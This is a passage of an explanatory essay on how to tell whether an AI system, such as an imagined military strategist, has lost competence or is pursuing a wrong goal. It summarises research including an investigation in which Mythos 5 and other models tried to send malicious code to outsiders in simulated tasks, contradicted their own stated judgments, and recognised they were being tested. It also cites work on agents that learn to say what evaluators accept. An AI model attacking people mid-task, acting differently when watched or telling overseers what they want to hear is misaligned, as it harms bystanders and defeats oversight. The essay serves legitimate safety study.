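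Much depends on that "presumably", because the formal definition requires that the agent did well by the intended objective in training, and AISI's investigators lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. If some training exercises had rewarded the model for overstepping its instructions, it was pursuing what had earned reward, and the fault lay in the rewards. In a separate assessment of other incidents, Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and could not identify a single root cause, but found that such reasoning had become less common in its models over time.

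### Whether skill made it worse

AISI's investigators also built 100 similar simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or fewer.

Some of the differences fit the prediction that a wrong goal does more damage in a more capable system. The rate rose from 8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 60% for the more capable Mythos 5. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. When Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 didn't go through with an attack, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, and a more capable model would overcome more of these.

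Later Anthropic models don't follow this pattern. Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none, and their reasoning mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. More capable models therefore don't necessarily show more of this behaviour. But the newer models also recognised much more often that their alignment might be being tested, so the investigators could not tell how much of the improvement would last outside a test. GPT-6 Astra's figure is uncertain for a related reason. In 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated, and it might behave differently in a real network.

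### A system with more than one answer

The gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did is hard to fit into the two-axis picture, which treats a system as having one goal that either carries over or doesn't. When asked directly, the model gave an answer its developers would approve of, but it acted against that answer in the middle of a long, difficult task. Five of the other six models in this part of the study also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training meant to instil good conduct may carry over well to answering questions and less well to long tasks, but they didn't have the information to test this.

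If this is right, such a system's goal depends partly on what it is doing at the time. The evidence so far comes from cybersecurity challenges, and nobody has shown the same gap in a model that plans military campaigns. But people deciding whether to use an AI strategist would naturally start by asking it questions. Before the war, it might correctly explain why one should offer terms to a nuclear-armed enemy while most of the enemy's army is intact. Three weeks into the campaign, with the enemy retreating and its own task unfinished, it could still recommend continuing the campaign.

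## How to tell the two failures apart, and why the remedy differs

Suppose the AI strategist loses its first battle among the islands. Its owner wanted to keep a port, because the enemy's leaders would probably accept terms if they failed to take it. The system sent its reserve brigade north to attack an armoured column. The brigade destroyed 60 vehicles, but the enemy took the port while it was away.

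The system may have been trying to hold the port and misjudged the threat to it. Or it may pursue destruction, in which case the column was the more valuable target. Either system would have given the same order, so the owner can't tell from this battle alone which one it is. But the owner has to find out before retraining it, because practice that would help a system that misjudged the threat could make one that pursues destruction more dangerous.

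### Scoring both goals

The owner can stage similar battles in a simulator and score each one separately on whether the port held and whether the column was destroyed. The two goals should agree in some of the battles, such as when the column is heading for the port. All the battles should take place among the islands, since good results in the desert wouldn't show that the system is still competent in the new theatre. The figures below are invented.

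| Result in the simulated island battles | A system that has lost competence | A system that pursues destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the port when destroying the column also saves it | 40% | 85% |
| Holds the port when it has to ignore the column | 35% | 15% |
| Destroys the column when it ought to ignore it | 40% | 85% |

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) made both checks on simulated mice in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They trained neural networks to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese, which was usually in the top left corner, and then tested them on mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Networks that had seen too few such mazes in training often missed the cheese. The same networks reliably found the cheese when it was in the corner, and tended to steer the mouse to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere, which suggests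 that the mice were not just getting lost. The researchers had never rewarded the networks for reaching the corner and only counted these visits afterwards.

In another of their tasks, mice collected keys to open chests and earned a reward only for the chests. Most training mazes had three keys and ten chests, so a mouse did well by collecting every key it could. The test mazes had ten keys and three chests, and the researchers counted the keys each mouse was carrying because any beyond three were useless. Networks trained only on mazes with plenty of keys did worse when keys were scarce, which looks more like a lack of practice than a wrong goal.

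These checks require someone to suspect a particular proxy goal. For an AI strategist, the obvious candidates are whatever its training counted or nearly counted, such as vehicles destroyed, ground taken, its own losses and the length of the war. A system that is properly pursuing a settlement may still have to destroy a great deal, so the owner would also need to compare a high proxy score with that of a good human staff in the same battles.

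### Whether the errors scatter or lean one way

The owner can also rerun one battle many times with nothing changed. A language model's answers vary between runs, so it may fail differently each time or keep making the same mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers' main measure is the share of error that comes from variance, which ranges from 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes to 1 if all its mistakes are inconsistent.

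Suppose two systems each play ten island scenarios 30 times, and each loses 60 of its 300 games. The first loses six games in every scenario. By the formula the researchers used for programming tests, 80% of its error is inconsistent. The second loses all 30 games in two scenarios and none in the rest, so none of its error is inconsistent. If the enemy offers a ceasefire only in those two scenarios, the owner has reason to suspect that the system has the wrong goal.

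Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. The questions covered science, general knowledge and AI safety, and the models also attempted 500 programming tasks. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that was inconsistent. This was also true when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, although both were about equally accurate. Model size had a less regular effect. In one family of models, the larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more inconsistent on the hardest ones.

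The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, an AI strategist planning a long campaign would tend to fail erratically. But they did this work in the summer of 2025, on models that are now well out of date. Their measurement also needs a known right answer, which is often missing in war. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers another explanation for the main result: on some questions, longer reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers, whichever model is answering.

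*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* raises a more serious problem for diagnosis by arguing that consistent errors can result from a lack of ability. KataGo, for example, fell into the same kind of trap game after game while trying to win. The critique also objects that the share of error that is inconsistent doesn't measure the total amount of error. A very capable system could pursue a harmful goal effectively while making very few mistakes, nearly all of them inconsistent. The "Hot Mess" team replied that some of its writing had overstated the implications for alignment, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what it had measured.

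A system that behaves inconsistently may still have the wrong goal. Claude Mythos 5 attacked in some of its simulated runs and held back in others. Rerunning a battle is therefore most useful for finding situations where a system reliably fails, which the owner can then examine by scoring the system on both goals.

### Whether a little help restores the results

Giving the system knowledge or practice without correcting its goal can show which failure occurred. Suppose the staff reruns the lost battle and correctly tells the system that enemy marines will land at the port that night. A system that wanted to hold the port but didn't foresee the landing should now keep the brigade there, while one that pursues destruction may still send it north after the column. This test works only if the marines don't offer more to destroy than the column does, because otherwise both systems would keep the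 brigade at the port.

A short retraining can also help tell the two failures apart. The engineers could retrain a copy on island battles where destroying the column also saves the port. If the copy then holds the port even in battles where it must ignore the column to do so, the original system probably lacked practice. If the copy improves only where the two goals agree, a wrong goal is more likely. Retraining on battles where the goals conflict could repair either failure, so success there wouldn't show which one the system had.

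When investigators of the July 2026 incident corrected Mythos 5's picture of the situation by adding evidence that its target was a real person, the model still attacked. An explicit instruction not to attack usually stopped it, but this shows only that the model could hold back when told to.

### Can behaviour settle the question?

There is an objection in principle to all these tests. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how a machine might work out what people want from what they do. They treat behaviour as the product of a goal R and a planner p, which turns goals into actions:

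behaviour = p(R)

You can't work out both what a strategist wants and how it plans from its behaviour alone. If it sends its brigade north and loses the port, it may have wanted the port and planned badly. It may equally have wanted to lose the port and planned perfectly, or had no goal and followed a fixed habit. Any goal can fit any behaviour under some assumption about how the strategist plans, and watching it in more situations doesn't remove the problem.

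Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably identify a system's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. Reversing both produces identical behaviour and barely lengthens the program, so "wants to win, plans badly" is about as simple as "wants to lose, plans well". The habit explanation may be simpler than either. They conclude that people who judge each other's aims must rely on shared assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone.

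A commenter on Mikulik's post about the two scales of robustness replied that people have such additional information all the time. They can often tell incompetence from bad intent, and engineers can experiment by prompting a system differently or retraining it. The commenter gave the example of a robot that searches for the plan that scores highest under a written formula. In a new setting the search may be too hard, so the robot scores badly, but its engineers still know what it was looking for because they wrote the formula.

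The reply seems right for most practical purposes. Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns an observer who knows everything about a fixed pattern of behaviour, but retraining changes the pattern. The owner still has to make some assumption, for instance that practice on battles where two goals coincide improves skill without changing the goal. That is plausible but could be false, so it is safer to use several tests that depend on different assumptions.

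Even an observer who knows an AI's goal may be unable to predict its next decision. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B and knows how each affects its present patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. The AI could have either of two models of how the disease works, both of which fit all the existing data. In one, A helps 20% of the new patients and B helps 80%. In the other, A helps 80% and B helps 40%. An observer who has only watched the AI treat its present patients can't tell which treatment it will choose for the new ones.

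Bellot and colleagues calculate how much the observer can still infer. For the new patients, B's success rate minus A's, as the AI sees it, could be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the existing data show that it is at least −0.4. If the AI instead pursues a proxy that agrees with health at least 90% of the time when a patient is healthy, the lower limit drops to −0.64. If nobody knows how the proxy relates to health, it drops to −1, which rules nothing out. Watching the AI in several different settings can narrow the range. But if the AI learns only that something has changed, and not how, an observer can't use its past behaviour to rule out any decision. Someone who has seen a strategist only in desert campaigns could therefore infer little about what it will do on learning that the enemy has some unknown new weapon.

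### KataGo, and a settlement that recedes

KataGo's collapse was a capability failure. It chose moves by estimating its chance of winning, and the estimate was badly wrong until just before it lost the ring. Looking further ahead often prevented the loss, and training on ring positions stopped the original attack without its developers changing what they rewarded. New attacks could still beat it, although its goal was still to win the game.

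A strategist that keeps winning battles while a settlement becomes less likely is harder to classify. It may be aiming to destroy the enemy, or it may be aiming for a settlement and wrongly predicting, as many human commanders have, that one more victory will make the enemy accept terms.

Before each operation, the staff could have the system forecast the chance of a settlement with and without the operation. If the system forecasts that an operation will make a settlement less likely and recommends it anyway, that is strong evidence of a wrong goal. If it forecasts that the operation will help, turns out to be wrong and lowers its next forecast, it has probably misjudged the enemy. A system that stays optimistic after four such mistakes gives more reason to suspect a wrong goal, especially if all its errors favour continuing the war. But its stated forecasts may have little to do with what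 drives its recommendations.

The staff could then correct the belief directly, by rerunning the decision with reliable evidence that the enemy's leaders will use nuclear weapons if they lose another division. Suppose a system that had misjudged them would now stop 90% of the time, and one that pursues destruction would stop 20% of the time. If the system carries on, the chance that it has the wrong goal depends on what the staff thought beforehand:

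| Chance of a wrong goal before the test | Chance after the system carries on |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 89% |

These figures are invented, but they show why the staff needs to know how the engineers trained the system. If training included many wars in which destruction and settlement called for different choices, the staff can reasonably start nearer 10%. If destruction brought a settlement every time, the staff should start higher.

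### Baiting a wrong goal

An enemy could cause a mixture of the two failures by learning what the system values and offering it at little loss to itself. No published experiment appears to have tested this on an AI strategist, so what follows is an inference from how exploitation and goal misgeneralisation work.

An enemy who notices that the strategist sends forces wherever it can destroy the most vehicles could set out inflatable tanks on a minor island. This would exploit poor perception, and it might also fool a system with the right goal if that system misclassified the tanks as a threat to the port. Better sensors would help. But the enemy could instead leave 40 real but obsolete tanks on the island. A system that pursues destruction could identify every tank correctly and still send the brigade, leaving the port open. Better sensors would then only force the enemy to use real tanks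 as bait.

The enemy doesn't need to separate the system's goals from its planning, because he only has to predict what it will do in the situation he sets up. He could try small baits first, and find that ten old tanks attract a patrol and forty attract a brigade. A program that trained against a copy of the system might find the right bait without anyone thinking about goals.

The closest human example is the Battle of Leyte Gulf in October 1944. Japan used its remaining carriers, which had few aircraft left, to draw Admiral William Halsey's fleet north. Halsey pursued them and left a strait unguarded. A powerful Japanese force came through it and attacked the much weaker American ships on the other side. Halsey's orders were that, if he got the chance to destroy the enemy fleet, doing so would be his main task. Because of exaggerated reports, he also believed that air attacks had already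 crippled the force that came through the strait. His decision therefore came from both a goal that favoured chasing the carriers and a mistaken belief, and a machine's decision could have the same two causes.

The staff could tell the two failures apart by rerunning the decision and giving the system the truth about the bait. If it keeps the brigade at the port once told that the tanks are inflatable, the enemy had deceived it. If it still sends the brigade when told that the tanks are real but obsolete and pose no threat, the enemy has found a goal he can exploit.

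### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | If the system has lost competence | If it pursues the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| More practice and better data | Can restore its skill | Can make it more effective at the wrong thing |
| Drafting a plan many times and combining the drafts | Reduces erratic mistakes but not consistent ones | Does little, because the drafts share the goal |
| Training on cases where the goals part | Provides some useful practice | Can correct the goal |
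| Scoring political results instead of wins | Does little for skill | Stops rewarding the proxy |

After a lost battle, an owner who hasn't diagnosed the failure will probably give the strategist more practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeat earlier researchers' warning that making skills more robust without preventing goal misgeneralisation could make outcomes worse. In the invented nuclear war, the excellent version of the destructive strategist was four times as likely as the mediocre one to provoke nuclear use.

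Hägele and colleagues tested combining drafts by averaging up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. A military could similarly combine draft plans before it issues orders, but not once its forces have moved.

To correct a goal, training has to include cases that expose it often enough to matter. If the cheese is outside the corner in only 1% of mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner gives up at most 1% of the available reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training for the highest average score can leave such a mouse uncorrected if the revealing mazes are no more common than the shortfall that training tolerates. They therefore trained some networks to reduce regret instead:

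regret = best achievable score − actual score

A second program searches for mazes in which the network's regret is high and adds them to the network's training. A mouse that always goes to the corner and ignores the cheese has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it is elsewhere, so the search tends to select the mazes that reveal its goal. Nobody has to guess the proxy goal beforehand. In theory, an agent that comes close enough to minimising its worst-case regret can't show severe goal misgeneralisation in any mix of the available mazes.

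The method helped a good deal, but not always. With ordinary training, the networks pursued the wrong goal until revealing mazes made up about 10% of training in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in a task where the cheese usually sat on a dish. In the corner task, all the regret-based versions learned the right goal when 1% of mazes were revealing, and some did so with fewer. The best version, which could also edit mazes and had access to the highest achievable score in each, performed well in all three tasks even when only one maze in 100,000 was revealing.

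The editing version had a considerable advantage because it used the highest achievable score for each maze, which a separate algorithm had found by solving the maze exactly. When it had to estimate that score from the best result so far, it did worse than ordinary training in the key task. Nobody can solve a war exactly, so a military would also have to use estimates, perhaps the best result that any system or human staff had achieved in the same scenario. The method also needs a simulator that can produce the revealing cases and score them correctly.

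Training on the wars with the lowest scores would avoid having to estimate regret, but it could fill training with hopeless wars, in which every strategy does badly and the choice of goal makes little difference. Regret is low in those wars because no strategy could have done much better.

For the scores to be correct, people have to judge the political results. Before seeing the count of destroyed vehicles, umpires could ask whether the enemy accepted terms, what the war cost and how close it came to nuclear use. Hägele and colleagues expect errors from a badly chosen training objective to make up a larger share of the total as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds. An owner who keeps rewarding wins would then have a strategist that keeps getting better at winning without ending the wars.

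Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The agent may learn to say whatever the evaluators would accept, which matches the truth in training but may not match it later. Training could still produce an honest agent, but the owner shouldn't treat a retrained strategist's account of its goal as proof of repair. The owner should also test the strategist on cases that were kept out of its training and in which the goals would lead to different actions.

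### What the commander sees

When a strategist loses competence, the commander will usually notice that the fighting is going badly. Attacks miss their targets, ammunition runs out early and the system's battle forecasts are often wrong. If the staff asks for the same plan twice, the system may give two very different answers. But with a blind spot like KataGo's, the plans look sound and the system's confidence stays high until a large force is suddenly lost.

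When the system has the wrong goal, the battles can still go well for weeks. Its battle forecasts come true, and it makes a good case for more forces and against every pause. The bad news comes from diplomats' reports that the enemy's terms are hardening or that enemy leaders are moving nuclear weapons. If the enemy is baiting the system, its victories may also be oddly easy, in places that the commander's own staff wouldn't have chosen to attack.

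The commander should therefore compare the system's forecasts of battles and of a settlement with what actually happens. If the battle forecasts start to fail, he can order smaller attacks while the staff looks for what has changed. If the battle forecasts stay accurate but a settlement gets further away, he should give the system no more forces until the staff has corrected its beliefs about the enemy and rerun its recent decisions.
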